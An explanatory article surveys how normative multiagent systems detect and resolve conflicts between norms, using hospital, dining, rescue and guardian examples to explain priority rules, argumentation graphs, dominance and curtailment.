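# Clear-cut conflicts and tradeoffs between norms in multiagent systems

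## What are norms in a multiagent system, and in what ways can they conflict?

A normative multiagent system is one in which explicit norms govern how independent agents interact. An agent, in the textbook sense, perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. In this field it is usually software, often representing a person or an organisation, though the people themselves can also count as agents. Different parties build the agents separately, and each agent follows its own interests, so no central programmer can coordinate the system by writing all of its behaviour. Norms coordinate it instead by defining what an agent must do, must not do or is entitled to do, and they leave everything else to the agent.

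Autonomous agents can break norms, and most researchers treat this possibility as part of the definition of a norm. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a railway platform behind a fence, with a door that opens only for a valid ticket. The fence makes it physically impossible to break the rule against riding without a ticket. This is called regimentation, and it works for some prohibitions. It does not work for an order to do something, because nobody can force an autonomous agent to act. Others can only attach consequences to its failure to act. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan, in a journal issue also titled *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* and edited by Villata (2018), add that regimentation takes away much of agents' autonomy. Sanctions after the fact preserve that autonomy, but they only work if violations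 can be observed, for example by a speed camera.

### The hospital example

Suppose that three stakeholders, meaning parties with requirements for the system, have to agree on the norms of a hospital. The example comes from Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021), in *Nova*, a framework in which agents negotiate over norms. Each stakeholder brings one requirement:

- R1, from the hospital administration: physicians should treat patients.
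- R2, from the legal department: physicians should not disclose patients' sensitive information without their consent.
- R3, from a government agency: government officers may access patients' information.

Each requirement is based on a value that the stakeholder wants the norms to serve. R1 serves patient safety, R2 privacy and R3 national security, and each stakeholder ranks its own value above the other two.

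To reason about such requirements, a computer needs them in a fixed form. Aydoğan and colleagues write every norm as t(subject, object, antecedent, consequent). The letter t gives the type: c for a commitment, p for a prohibition, a for an authorization. The subject is the party the norm is about, and the object is the party on the other side of the relationship. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is what the norm then requires, forbids or authorizes. In this notation the three requirements become:

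- n1 = c(physician, hospital administration, true, treat)
- n2 = p(physician, hospital administration, true, disclose information)
- n3 = a(government officer, hospital administration, case, access patient information)

The antecedent "true" means the norm applies unconditionally. In n3, the antecedent "case" means the agency has presented a case for needing the information. A specification is a set of norms, such as {n1, n2, n3}, chosen for the system as a whole.

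R2 forbids disclosure *without consent*, but its translation, n2, forbids all disclosure, so a physician who shares a file with the patient's consent would still violate n2. A closer translation is p(physician, hospital administration, ¬consent, disclose information), where ¬ means "not". The notation allows this, and the difference matters below.

The form comes from *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, in which Singh developed it for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a project where laboratories, teachers and members of the public share underwater vehicles, buoys and datasets that no single party owns. Singh's version also has a slot for the organisation in which the norm arises, and two more types of norm, sanctions and powers to change other norms. The hospital example does not need these, but it keeps Singh's central idea that norms are *directed*, meaning that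 each norm holds between two named parties, so it is clear who answers to whom when something goes wrong.

### The life of a norm

A norm usually starts out *conditional*, meaning that its antecedent does not hold yet. Once the antecedent holds, the norm is *detached*, or in force. n1 and n2 are detached from the start because their antecedent is "true". n3 stays conditional until the agency presents its case. If there is a deadline for doing so and the agency misses it, n3 has *expired*, which does not count as a violation. A norm in force ends up either *satisfied* or *violated*, and what counts as satisfaction or violation depends on the type of norm.

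| Type | Satisfied when | Violated when | Who answers to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (n1) | the subject brings about the consequent | the norm is in force and the consequent fails to come about | subject to object: the physician to the hospital |
| Prohibition (n2) | the consequent never occurs | the norm is in force and the subject brings about the consequent | subject to object: the physician to the hospital |
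| Authorization (n3) | the subject exercises it | the norm is in force and the subject cannot exercise it | object to subject: the hospital to the officer |

Commitments and authorizations can be satisfied early. For example, if a surgeon has committed to operating in an emergency and operates before the emergency begins, the commitment is already satisfied.

The authorization in the last row of the table can be violated, unlike a permission in ordinary deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If you may enter the library and choose not to, you have broken no rule, and if the door is locked, the permission alone gives you no complaint against anyone. An authorization also requires the party that grants it to support its exercise. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2017), in *KONT*, a framework for comparing specifications, describe it as in effect a prohibition on the authorizing party.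 The hospital must not block the officer once the condition holds, so if the officer presents a case and the hospital's records system still refuses access, the hospital has violated n3.

Sources differ on who can violate an authorization. For Singh, it is the party who receives it. In one of Singh's examples, an instrument owner authorizes a colleague to use the instrument between seven and nine in the evening. The colleague violates the authorization on Singh's definition by using the instrument at ten, whereas on the later definition the owner violates it by locking the instrument away at eight. Aydoğan and colleagues state the later definition inconsistently. At one point they count an authorization as violated whenever it is in force and the consequent never occurs. Taken literally, that would put the hospital in the wrong if the officer lost interest in the file. Elsewhere they make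 the violation depend on the officer being *unable* to act, as Kafalı and colleagues do, which is the sensible reading and the one used in the table.

### When fulfilling one norm breaks another

*Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a literature survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, defines two norms as conflicting when fulfilling one violates the other. This definition fits the hospital well, but only in particular circumstances.

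Ordinarily, a physician can satisfy both n1 and n2 by treating patients and keeping their information confidential. Suppose a nearby accident brings in unconscious patients, who cannot be asked for consent. The hospital is short of physicians, and those on duty need to discuss the patients' histories with colleagues from elsewhere. If treatment is impossible without disclosure, a physician can satisfy R1 or R2 only by violating the other. With n2 as printed, this conflict would arise even for a patient who had consented. The version with ¬consent limits it to cases like this one, where consent can't be obtained.

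Aydoğan and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim about the emergency, that norms on sharing information "might hinder treatment efficiency". If the rule only slows treatment down, the physician can still comply with both norms, so strictly speaking they do not conflict. This case is easy to confuse with a conflict, but it is already a kind of tradeoff, because it gives up some patient safety for the sake of privacy.

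R2 and R3 conflict when a patient is involved in a national security case, because the officer is entitled to the information but the physicians who hold it are not allowed to share it.

Neither clash is visible in the formulas alone, because the consequents of n1, n2 and n3 are three different propositions: "treat", "disclose information" and "access patient information". The norms clash because in some situations hospital staff cannot treat, or give access, without disclosing. Santos and colleagues call such conflicts *indirect* in their survey. A conflict is *direct* if comparing the norms is enough to find it, as when one norm obliges an agent to do p and another forbids the same agent to do p. It is indirect if one norm obliges q, the other forbids p, and doing q implies doing p. A program that looks for indirect conflicts therefore needs a model of the domain as well as a list of norms.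 Kafalı and colleagues, for instance, call a specification consistent if it never prohibits an agent from bringing about something that it also authorizes or commits the same agent to bring about, when both norms would be in force. The three hospital norms pass that test until someone adds the fact that treating can involve disclosing.

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) divide conflicts more finely in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*. They call a conflict "direct" only when the norms concern equivalent behaviours, "indirect" when one behaviour entails the other, and "intersecting" when the behaviours overlap but neither entails the other. Santos and colleagues retell a standard example of partial overlap from a simulated rescue operation. One norm obliges an agent to deploy a sensor at a grid position with X between 10 and 50 and Y between 5 and 45. Another forbids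 deploying it where X is between 5 and 60 and Y is between 15 and 40. The norms conflict only where these areas overlap, with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 15 to 40.

Conflicts also differ by the types of norm involved. If one norm obliges an action and another forbids it, the agent will violate one of them whatever it does. If the first norm only permits the action, the agent can comply with both by not doing it. Some researchers call these strong and weak conflicts. Others call the second kind an inconsistency, because they reserve "conflict" for norms that an agent cannot jointly comply with, and a permission requires no action.

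R2 and R3 conflict more strongly than that test implies, because n3 is an authorization. The test would class them as a weak conflict at most, since the officer could always decline to look. But once the officer has presented a case and asks for the file, the hospital must ensure that the officer gets it. If a physician hands it over, the physician violates n2 and is accountable to the hospital. If nobody does, the hospital violates n3 and is accountable to the officer. The conflict is therefore as strong as one between an obligation and a prohibition, except that which party is in violation depends on whether the file is handed over.

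Norms of the same type can conflict too. For example, two commitments may require a physician to be in two operating theatres at once. Conflicts can also arise from roles. In an example that Santos and colleagues take from the logicians Laurence Cholvy and Frédéric Cuppens, a Christian ought not to kill, and a soldier ought to kill when ordered to. Each role is free of conflict on its own, but the two conflict when one person occupies both.

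The last division is between detecting conflicts at *design time*, before the system runs, and at *run time*, while agents are acting and norms are coming into force and lapsing. Design-time checking lets designers repair the specification in advance. This is attractive for a hospital, where a conflict could otherwise surface during a patient's treatment, but it depends on the designer having foreseen the relevant situations. All the detection methods in the survey, whether design-time or run-time, compare norms two at a time, so they miss conflicts that arise only among three or more norms. For example, if a physician has made three commitments and has time for any two of them but not all three, no pair is in conflict, and a pairwise check won't detect the problem.

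### Clear-cut conflicts and tradeoffs

All of these divisions describe how a conflict arises. How hard it is to resolve is a separate matter, and here Aydoğan and colleagues draw the line that the rest of the subject turns on. Existing methods, they argue, can deal with "clear-cut conflicts", but in practice there are also tradeoffs among alternative specifications, "with no apparent resolution". The second word has an earlier history. Kafalı and colleagues had used "tradeoff" for a move between two specifications that are both already as good as they can be, so that a gain on one dimension has to be a loss on the other. (If a specification can still be improved on both dimensions, it is simply a poor specification.)

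Neither work formally defines the difference between the two kinds of case, so these definitions are inferred from how the works use the terms. A conflict is *clear-cut* if an accepted priority or a narrower wording of one of the norms settles it. A *tradeoff* is a choice between consistent specifications where serving one value better means serving another worse and the parties have no agreed ranking.

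Olson and colleagues give a small, clear-cut example. A woman named Karli tells her software assistant not to share her medical records. After she marries, she tells it that it may let her husband know what prescriptions she takes. The two statements are inconsistent, but hardly anyone would be unsure what to do. The second is later and narrower, so it makes an exception to the first, and everything else in her records stays private. The conflict is also easier to resolve because both norms come from Karli, who has the authority to amend her own instructions.

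The emergency conflict between R1 and R2 can be just as clear-cut, depending on where the hospital is. In the United States, privacy rules under HIPAA, the federal health-insurance law, always let a hospital disclose a patient's information without the patient's authorization when treatment requires it, according to emergency guidance from the health department, HHS (2025). The law already contains this exception, so R2 as stated in the example is stricter than the law. Whether a conflict is clear-cut therefore depends on what else the parties have accepted as well as on the two norms, so hospitals can differ on whether the same conflict is settled.

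Removing the conflict between R2 and R3 from the specification involves a small tradeoff. There are at least two ways to do it, each of which narrows one norm and leaves the other unchanged. The first relaxes the prohibition, so that physicians may not disclose information unless the patient consents *or* the agency has presented a case. The second tightens the authorization, so that the officer may see the file if the agency has presented a case *and* the patient consents. Both specifications are consistent, because the physician may hand over the file whenever the officer is entitled to it. They differ only in whether a patient under investigation can refuse. The government agency will want the first and the legal department the second, and the stakeholders have accepted no rule that ranks national security against privacy.

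## How do priority rules settle a clear-cut conflict?

A priority rule settles a conflict by determining which of the two norms prevails wherever they clash. Most of the resolution methods that Santos and colleagues survey work this way. The others rewrite one of the norms, for example by curtailment, which adds constraints to a norm until it no longer overlaps with the other.

### Three principles from law

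The priorities usually come from three legal principles. Under one of them, *lex posterior*, the later norm prevails. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) gives an example in which someone tells you "You must help cook on Monday" and then adds "You cannot help cook in the morning". Both norms cover Monday morning, so the later one prevails and you must not help cook then.

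Under *lex specialis*, the more specific norm prevails. The standard example, from the philosopher John Horty, is a pair of etiquette rules: don't eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers. The example doesn't specify who issued these rules or which came first, so the conflict can be settled only by comparing their content. The asparagus rule is more specific, so a diner served asparagus follows it.

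Under *lex superior*, the norm from the higher authority prevails, just as a higher court's decision takes precedence over a lower court's. For example, if a ward manager tells physicians to share test results with a visiting researcher but the hospital administration forbids it, the physicians should follow the administration.

Each priority rule applies only under certain conditions. Murat Şensoy and colleagues spelled out some of these for OWL-POLAR, a language for writing norms that a program can reason about. According to Santos and colleagues, Şensoy's group allows the "later" rule only when the same authority issued both norms, because dates can be misleading when the authorities differ. If a government agency issues a rule in March and a hospital issues a contrary one in April, the hospital has not repealed the agency's rule. Şensoy's group allows the "more specific" rule only when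 both norms belong to the same organisation and the narrower norm can count as an exception to the wider one. The "higher authority" rule requires an accepted ranking of the issuers.

### What counts as an exception

It is harder than it looks to say when a narrower norm is an exception to a wider one. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, gives an exact test for obligations. One obligation overrides another if three conditions hold:

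1. Nobody can bring about both consequents, given the fixed facts of the domain.
2. The antecedent of the overriding obligation implies the antecedent of the other, but not the reverse.
3. The consequent of the overridden obligation is compatible with the antecedent of the overriding one.

The asparagus rule passes because you can't both use and not use your fingers, being served asparagus is a special case of eating, and you can be served asparagus without using your fingers.

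The third condition excludes rules about what to do after breaking another rule, which logicians call *contrary-to-duty* obligations. A well-known example is "Do not kill, but if you kill, do it gently". The second half meets the first two conditions, so without the third it would override the first half, and a gentle killer would have done nothing wrong. It doesn't meet the third because you can't refrain from killing in a situation where you kill. A hospital rule that physicians who disclose a file must disclose only the relevant pages has the same form, and it doesn't permit the disclosure itself.

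Parent's work belongs to *defeasible* deontic logic, in which a norm applies by default but can stop applying when new information arrives. If the ban on eating with your fingers is the only rule, it covers asparagus too. Once someone adds the asparagus rule, the ban no longer covers asparagus, but a third rule, to put your napkin on your lap, still applies to asparagus eaters.

Older logics that rank possible worlds from better to worse get this wrong. In these logics, nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but people do in the best worlds that contain asparagus. It follows that the best worlds contain no asparagus, so the logics imply that you ought not to be served any. Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception". One earlier repair avoids the fallacy but loses the general ban on eating with fingers altogether, so behaviour can no longer be checked against it.

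Parent's solution uses two rankings, one for how good a world is and one for how normal it is. A world where the diner follows the asparagus rule doesn't count as violating the general ban on eating with fingers, so it is as good as a world with no asparagus and no eating with fingers. A hospital that audits its physicians would face the same problem, because a disclosure that an emergency rule requires shouldn't appear as a violation, but the ban on other disclosures must stay in force for the audit to work.

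### When the later norm is the more general one

*Lex posterior* and *lex specialis* can give opposite results. Karli's permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions prevailed under both principles because it was later and narrower than her ban on sharing her medical records. If she had given the permission first and the ban second, *lex posterior* would revoke her husband's access, while *lex specialis* would preserve it. She could have meant either, since she may have changed her mind or taken the exception for granted.

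In the calculus of Olson and colleagues, the later norm takes priority. Specific behaviours inherit prohibitions from general ones, so if you may not cook, you may not cook vegetables. General behaviours inherit obligations from specific ones, so if you must help cook, you must cook. These inferences hold by default, but a later contradictory statement from the same speaker can block them.

The order of the statements therefore changes the result. If someone says "do not cook vegetables" and then "you must help cook vegetables", the second statement makes an exception for helping, and cooking peppers on your own stays forbidden. If the order is reversed, the prohibition cancels the entire obligation. The calculus treats permissions the same way, so Karli's husband would lose his access.

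Olson and colleagues go further and call *lex specialis* a "red herring". They argue that when the more specific norm wins regardless of which came first, the norms never conflicted. For example, you can comply with both "You must cook on Monday" and "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning" by cooking something else. When two norms do contradict each other, the later one wins.

This calculus is designed for one person revising their wishes and describes that well, but it fits a rulebook less well. Under its first theorem, when norms about the same behaviour apply in overlapping contexts, the later norm always wins. So a child who learns the asparagus rule before the general ban would have to conclude that asparagus needs cutlery. Olson and colleagues acknowledge the difference in purpose, noting that Horty, who was more concerned with legal theory, treated norms as a set without any order.

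NoA, an agent architecture by Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman that Santos and colleagues describe, resolves the disagreement differently. A norm about a special case overrules a norm about the general one, and the "later" rule applies when the norms cover the same activity or overlap only partly. Under this approach, Karli's husband would keep his access. Andrés García-Camino and colleagues instead put their criteria (date, specificity and a stated level of importance) in a fixed order and apply several in sequence where one is not enough. This always produces an answer, but the parties then have to accept the order of the criteria as another priority.

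Olson and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in a dialogue agent called SocialBot. The method uses *negation as failure*, which means treating a statement as false if the program can't derive it. The agent can therefore keep every instruction unchanged and work out which ones still apply. They gave SocialBot dialogues covering every type of conflict in their classification, and it answered all the questions about the user's preferences correctly.

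### Choosing among many norms

The three principles compare norms two at a time, but an agent with many norms also has to decide which set of them to keep. *An Argumentation Inspired Heuristic for Resolving Normative Conflict* (Oren, Luck and colleagues, 2008) uses a graph to make this choice. In its example, Alice has promised Bob that she would go to the theatre and promised her sick mother that she would visit her in hospital. She also has to cook dinner for her friends and write a paper for her boss.

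In the *conflict graph*, each norm is a node and each conflict is an edge. The theatre and the paper each conflict with both the hospital and the dinner, so the four obligations form a ring. Alice can keep either pair of opposite nodes, the theatre and the paper or the hospital and the dinner.

Each edge initially runs both ways, meaning that the two norms *attack* each other. The agent then removes some of these attacks based on its preferences over the people who imposed the norms. If Alice ranks one person above another, she deletes the attack by the less important person's norm on the more important person's norm.

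| Conflict | Alice's preference | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre and hospital | none | both |
| Theatre and dinner | Bob above friends | theatre attacks dinner |
| Hospital and paper | boss above mother | paper attacks hospital |
| Dinner and paper | boss above friends | paper attacks dinner |

Attacks remain, so Alice has to drop some norms. Oren and colleagues compare three ways of doing it.

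The simplest method is to pick an attack at random, drop the norm under attack, and repeat until no attacks are left. If Alice starts with the hospital's attack on the theatre, she drops the theatre. The paper's attacks then eliminate the hospital and the dinner, leaving only the paper. With a luckier first pick, she keeps both the theatre and the paper.

The second method keeps a *maximal conflict-free set*, a largest set in which no norm attacks another. Alice has two such sets, {theatre, paper} and {hospital, dinner}, and picks one at random. She might pick the second, even though the paper norm outranks both norms in it. Pruning doesn't help, because a one-way attack still counts as a conflict.

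The third method comes from argumentation theory, which studies which arguments a reasoner can accept together when some attack others. It requires a set of norms to be *admissible*, meaning that no member attacks another and that whenever an outside norm attacks a member, some member attacks that norm back. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no further norm can join without making it inadmissible. {Theatre, paper} qualifies because nothing attacks the paper, and both members attack the hospital, which is the only norm that attacks the theatre. {Hospital, dinner} is not admissible because the paper attacks both norms and neither attacks it back. Alice therefore goes to the theatre and writes the paper.

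Without pruning based on the preferences, every norm attacks its attackers and so defends itself. Both pairs are then preferred extensions, and Alice would again have to choose at random.

The full example has a fifth norm, a permission from a superior to delay the paper. Alice prefers permissions to obligations, so the permission attacks the paper obligation, which can't attack back. This leaves two preferred extensions: {theatre, delay} and {hospital, dinner, delay}. Oren and colleagues choose the larger, so Alice breaks her promise to Bob. She never ranked her mother above Bob, though. The hospital wins only because its extension also includes the dinner, regardless of how much either promise matters.

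Oren and colleagues tested the three methods on random graphs of 16 norms, varying the number of conflicts from zero to the maximum and averaging ten runs for each number. The maximal conflict-free set kept the most norms, by definition. Preferred extensions kept more than random dropping, except where there were so few or so many conflicts that the results converged. Counting the norms that survive is a limited measure for an agent that cares more about some norms than others. Loops of odd length are another difficulty. If three norms attack one another in a circle, each attacking only the next, then each norm's only defender is a norm it conflicts with, so the only admissible set is the empty one.

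*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020), a master's dissertation posted online in 2025, connects the graph to the legal principles. It colours the nodes so that no two conflicting norms share a colour, which makes each colour a conflict-free set. The program keeps the colour with the highest score, which can be the number of conflicts that its norms win under any of the three principles. The printed formula for *lex posterior* rewards the earlier norm, so its inequality needs reversing. In Alice's ring of four, two colours are enough. With her preferences, {theatre, paper} wins three conflicts and {hospital, dinner} wins none.

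The method is flexible, but it scores whole sets, so a norm that loses its conflict can still be kept because other norms of the same colour win theirs. It can also discard more norms than necessary. Joyce gives a six-norm graph where using the fewest colours puts two norms in each set, although three of the norms could coexist.

More recent logics also use attacks between arguments, but they build the arguments from the norms themselves. In *Defeasible Normative Reasoning*, Ofer Arieli, Kees van Berkel and Christian Straßer (2024) annotate each step of a proof so that a reader can see why a norm applies or has been overridden. In *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, van Berkel and Straßer (2025) handle exceptions, contrary-to-duty obligations and dilemmas in one calculus, because most earlier systems don't model how these interact.

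### Dominance that depends on the situation

Oren and colleagues assume that an agent that drops a norm ignores it for good, and they leave out conditional norms. This is too crude for many conflicts, which are short-lived. In *Coco*, Ajmeri, Jiang and colleagues resolve conflicts between commitments at run time. In their main example, a child falls ill, and her guardian has to take her to her paediatrician when his employer expects him at work.

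Coco separates general commitments, called *schemas*, from the *instances* that bind particular people at particular times. A schema names a debtor, who owes the commitment, and a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it. It also has an antecedent, a consequent and a deadline. The two schemas here are:

- **Guardian commitment:** if the child is sick, the guardian brings her to the paediatrician within three time units.
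- **Work commitment:** if it is a working hour, the employee is at work immediately.

The child falls ill at time 10, which creates an instance of the guardian commitment and puts it in force. At time 11 a working hour begins, and an instance of the work commitment also comes into force. Coco's background knowledge includes the facts that nobody can be in two places at once and that the paediatrician and the workplace are in different places. The program infers from these facts that the two instances conflict.

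A *dominance* rule resolves the conflict by making a guardian instance dominate a work instance when both are in force and the same person owes both. If the guardian takes the child to the paediatrician at 11, he satisfies the guardian commitment and does not violate the work commitment, because Coco doesn't count a dominated commitment as violated. If he goes to work instead, he satisfies the work commitment at 11 but violates the guardian commitment when its deadline passes at 13.

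Dominance can depend on further facts. Suppose the guardian's wife is also responsible for the child and has the day off, while he is due at work. A second rule makes the commitment of an available guardian dominate that of an unavailable one, so her commitment dominates his duty to take the child. Since a dominated commitment can't defeat anything else, that duty can't defeat his work commitment, and he should go to work. A third rule covers the case where neither is available, and gives the duty to whoever is closer. As printed, it lets the commitments of two equally distant guardians dominate each other. This breaks Coco's requirement that dominance be a strict partial order, in which no commitment can dominate itself, even through a chain of others.

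Coco uses *answer-set programming* to find out which commitments stand. The programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver looks for *stable models*, which are sets of conclusions that the rules support and that don't undermine one another. When the first guardian is the only one, nothing dominates his duty to the child, so that duty stands and the work commitment is dominated. This is the only stable model. The commitments that don't give way to a conflicting one form the *nondominated set*.

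Under Theorem 1 of the paper, this procedure gives a single answer exactly when the program can determine, for every pair of conflicting commitments in force, which one dominates. The formal definition behind the theorem is stricter than the program's rule because it excludes a commitment if any conflicting one dominates it, even one that is itself dominated. Taken literally, the definition would excuse the guardian from work even when his wife is free to take the child, so the program's rule is the better guide.

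If the designer removes the dominance rule from the original case, the program still detects the conflict but has no way to settle it. The solver then returns at least two stable models, which give two rival answers:

- {guardian commitment}: he takes the child to the paediatrician and misses work.
- {work commitment}: he goes to work and the child misses the paediatrician.

Each set is free of conflict, and neither can include the other commitment. Ajmeri and colleagues treat more than one model as a sign that the dominance rules are incomplete. Coco doesn't choose between the two answers, whereas an agent using the conflict graph would pick one at random.

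## How can rewriting a norm remove a clear-cut conflict?

A program can change the wording of one norm so that it no longer conflicts with another, instead of ranking the two. It can do this if each norm specifies the agent, role, action and period it applies to. A norm may also have *constraints*, which limit the values its variables can take, for example to grid positions between 10 and 50.

### Finding the overlap

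Before rewriting anything, a program has to find out where two norms overlap. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, compare a prohibition with an obligation or a permission by checking three things:

1. Do the agents, roles and actions match? The program uses *unification*, which means looking for values of the variables that make the two descriptions identical.
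2. Can the constraints of both norms hold together once the variables have those values?
3. Do the periods in which the norms are active overlap?

The norms conflict only if all three answers are yes. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues give an example in *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*. One norm permits any agent to send a bid of 20 to agent ag1, and another forbids agent ag2 to send any bid to anyone. Both norms cover a bid of 20 from ag2 to ag1, so that bid is both permitted and forbidden. If the ban covered only bids above 50, no bid could meet the constraints of both norms, and they would not conflict.

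For indirect conflicts, the program uses rules about how actions are related. In an example from Vasconcelos and colleagues, evacuating stranded workers consists of gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to them and lifting them out. An obligation to evacuate therefore becomes an obligation to do each of these things, and the obligation to fly conflicts with a ban on flying in bad weather. Similar rules cover delegation, so if a commander passes a duty on to a sergeant, the program also checks it against the sergeant's prohibitions.

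The check only compares prohibitions with other norms, so it would miss the guardian's conflict in Coco, which is between two commitments. It also assumes that norms have no antecedents. For norms that have them, Santos and colleagues describe a related method by Vasconcelos and Norman. It examines a contract's rules in advance and adds constraints wherever two rules could apply at the same time and create conflicting norms.

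### Curtailment

To *curtail* a norm, the program adds the negated constraints of the other norm to it. In an example from Santos and colleagues, one norm forbids an agent to deploy X for values from 5 up to but not including 10, and another obliges the agent to deploy X for values strictly between 8 and 10.

Suppose the program curtails the prohibition. The obligation's constraints are X > 8 and X < 10, and their negations are X ≤ 8 and X ≥ 10. The program makes one copy of the prohibition for each negation:

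- 5 ≤ X < 10 and X ≤ 8, which leaves the values from 5 to 8.
- 5 ≤ X < 10 and X ≥ 10, which no value satisfies, so the program discards this copy.

The agent may now deploy X between 8 and 10, as the obligation requires, and the prohibition still covers 5 to 8.

If the program curtails the obligation instead, it negates the prohibition's constraints, which gives X < 5 or X ≥ 10. No value strictly between 8 and 10 satisfies either constraint, so nothing is left of the obligation. Either rewrite removes the conflict, but both norms remain only if the program curtails the prohibition.

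The program makes several copies because a value falls outside the other norm if it breaks *any* of that norm's constraints. In symbols, ¬(a ∧ b) is equivalent to ¬a ∨ ¬b. The sensor example from the rescue operation shows why the program keeps every copy that isn't empty. The prohibition covers X from 5 to 60, but the obligation covers only 10 to 50. Curtailing the prohibition therefore leaves two strips, one with X below 10 and one with X above 50. Keeping just one strip would also remove the conflict, but it would lift more of the prohibition than necessary.

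Splitting a norm like this works for prohibitions, because an agent that obeys a ban on each strip obeys the ban on both. It does not work for an obligation to deploy a sensor *somewhere* in an area, because the agent would then have to deploy two sensors instead of one. Kollingbaum and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every norm applies to all values of its variables, which they acknowledge leaves out important cases. If the obligation requires only one position, the sensor norms don't conflict, since the agent can deploy the sensor at Y = 10 and the ban starts at Y = 15.

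### Which norm to curtail

Curtailment needs a separate rule to determine which norm to change. Kollingbaum and colleagues add *curtailment policies* for this. Each policy describes two norms and states when the program should curtail one in favour of the other. For example, a policy might curtail a prohibition if someone declared it before the conflicting permission, which amounts to *lex posterior*. Vasconcelos and colleagues also write *lex superior* as a policy, using a ranking of roles. Priority rules therefore still determine which norm is curtailed, but that norm stops applying only where the two overlap.

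When no policy covers a conflict, the program of Vasconcelos and colleagues curtails the new norm. This is the opposite of *lex posterior*, under which the newer norm prevails. Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues always curtail the prohibition in *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems* (2007), though they note that obligations should be curtailed instead in systems where agents ought not to act while norms conflict. None of these defaults depends on the norms' purposes.

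Kollingbaum and colleagues describe a research project whose contract with its funder forbids anyone to publish the data. A free data-analysis service obliges its users to publish theirs. If the project's software agent accepts the service's terms, the program curtails the ban until nothing is left, then deletes it. This removes the conflict, but it also removes the funder's protection without the funder's consent.

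In the rescue operation, the team's own helicopters can't fly safely in the bad weather, and the team can get help from an allied team only by sharing drone intelligence, which another norm forbids. The program works out an exception for each option. One lets the commander fly to the workers' location despite the weather, and the other lets the team share intelligence about that location with one contact in the allied team. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave it to the people on the team to decide which is preferable.

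### Renegotiating a contract

If a norm is part of a contract, the parties can also agree to change it, as stakeholders do in Nova. *Norm Refinement*, by Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, shows how the NoA architecture can help the parties find a change that works. In its example, a company hires a research facility to analyse data and forbids it to disclose the data. As in the funder's case, a free service would require the facility to publish the data. A commercial service would keep the data private, but the contract doesn't allow the facility to spend money on it.

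For each obligation, a NoA agent lists the actions that would fulfil it and checks which comply with its other norms. The obligation is *strongly consistent* if all the actions comply, *weakly consistent* if at least one does, and *inconsistent* if none do. Weak consistency is enough for the agent to fulfil the obligation without violating another norm.

The paper illustrates the possible changes with toy blocks. An agent has to move block *a* off block *r*, but a prohibition forbids it to move *a* off any block. The obligation is inconsistent, and there are three ways to repair it:

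- **Narrow the prohibition.** If it only forbids moving *a* off block *s*, every way of fulfilling the obligation is allowed, so the obligation becomes strongly consistent.
- **Widen the obligation.** If the agent may move any block off any other, it can move *b* and leave *a* where it is. The obligation becomes weakly consistent, since moving *a* is still forbidden.
- **Add a permission.** A temporary permission can override the prohibition. If it covers only one place to put *a*, the obligation becomes weakly consistent. If it covers every place, the obligation becomes strongly consistent.

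Widening an agent's obligation can remove a conflict because the agent fulfils the obligation by performing any one of the listed actions. If the agent had to perform all of them, as the curtailment method assumes, widening the obligation would only create more conflicts.

The company in the example can lift the ban on disclosure, so that the facility can use the free service, or it can approve the cost of the commercial one. The analysis in *Norm Refinement* identifies both solutions. The company then has to decide whether to give up confidentiality or money, so unlike the funder, it has a say before it loses its protection.

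### Learning a revision from examples

Sometimes one whole set of norms conflicts with another. Li studies *institutions*, which are sets of norms that govern agents in pursuit of some goal, in *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions*. Institutions that govern the same agents are likely to conflict because different people designed them for different goals.

Suppose a university requires medical students to bring a patient's file to a seminar, and a teaching hospital forbids them to take files off the premises. According to Santos and colleagues, Li's method would deal with this in four steps:

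1. Translate both rulebooks into logic programs for answer-set programming, the technique that Coco also uses.
2. Generate every possible sequence of events, and find those in which something is true in one institution and false in the other at the same time. Here, these would be the sequences in which a student has to take a file to a seminar.
3. Mark these sequences as negative examples, meaning outcomes that the revised rules must exclude. A form of machine learning called *inductive logic programming* then searches for changes to the rules that exclude them.
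4. Choose the revision that makes the fewest changes.

The method revises only the lower-ranked institution's rules. If the hospital ranks above the university, the university's rule might change to cover only files that the hospital has released. This resembles *lex superior*, except that the university's rule stays in force in revised form.

Santos and colleagues report that the method finds all possible revisions and that each removes the conflict. Choosing the revision with the fewest changes is a reasonable way to respect the original design, but a small edit can have a large effect. Deleting the seminar rule would also remove the conflict, and might count as a smaller change than adding a condition to it.

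Inductive learning can also help to write new rules. In *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011) propose a method in which designers develop a rulebook step by step from use cases, using a program that can generate new rules and revise existing ones.

### How much computation it takes

Curtailment can take a lot of computation. Suppose a new norm conflicts with *n* existing norms, each with *c* constraints. If the program curtails the new norm, the first conflict can split it into *c* copies. The program then has to check each copy against the next existing norm, which can split it into *c* more, and so on. In the worst case this produces cⁿ copies, which is more than a million for four constraints and ten norms.

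The number of copies depends on which norm is curtailed. If the program keeps the new norm whole and curtails the ten existing ones, it produces at most *n* × *c* copies, or 40 if the new norm also has four constraints. Vasconcelos and colleagues curtail the new norm by default, which can produce more copies in this situation. They consider the worst case unlikely in practice, because a new norm will rarely conflict with every existing one.

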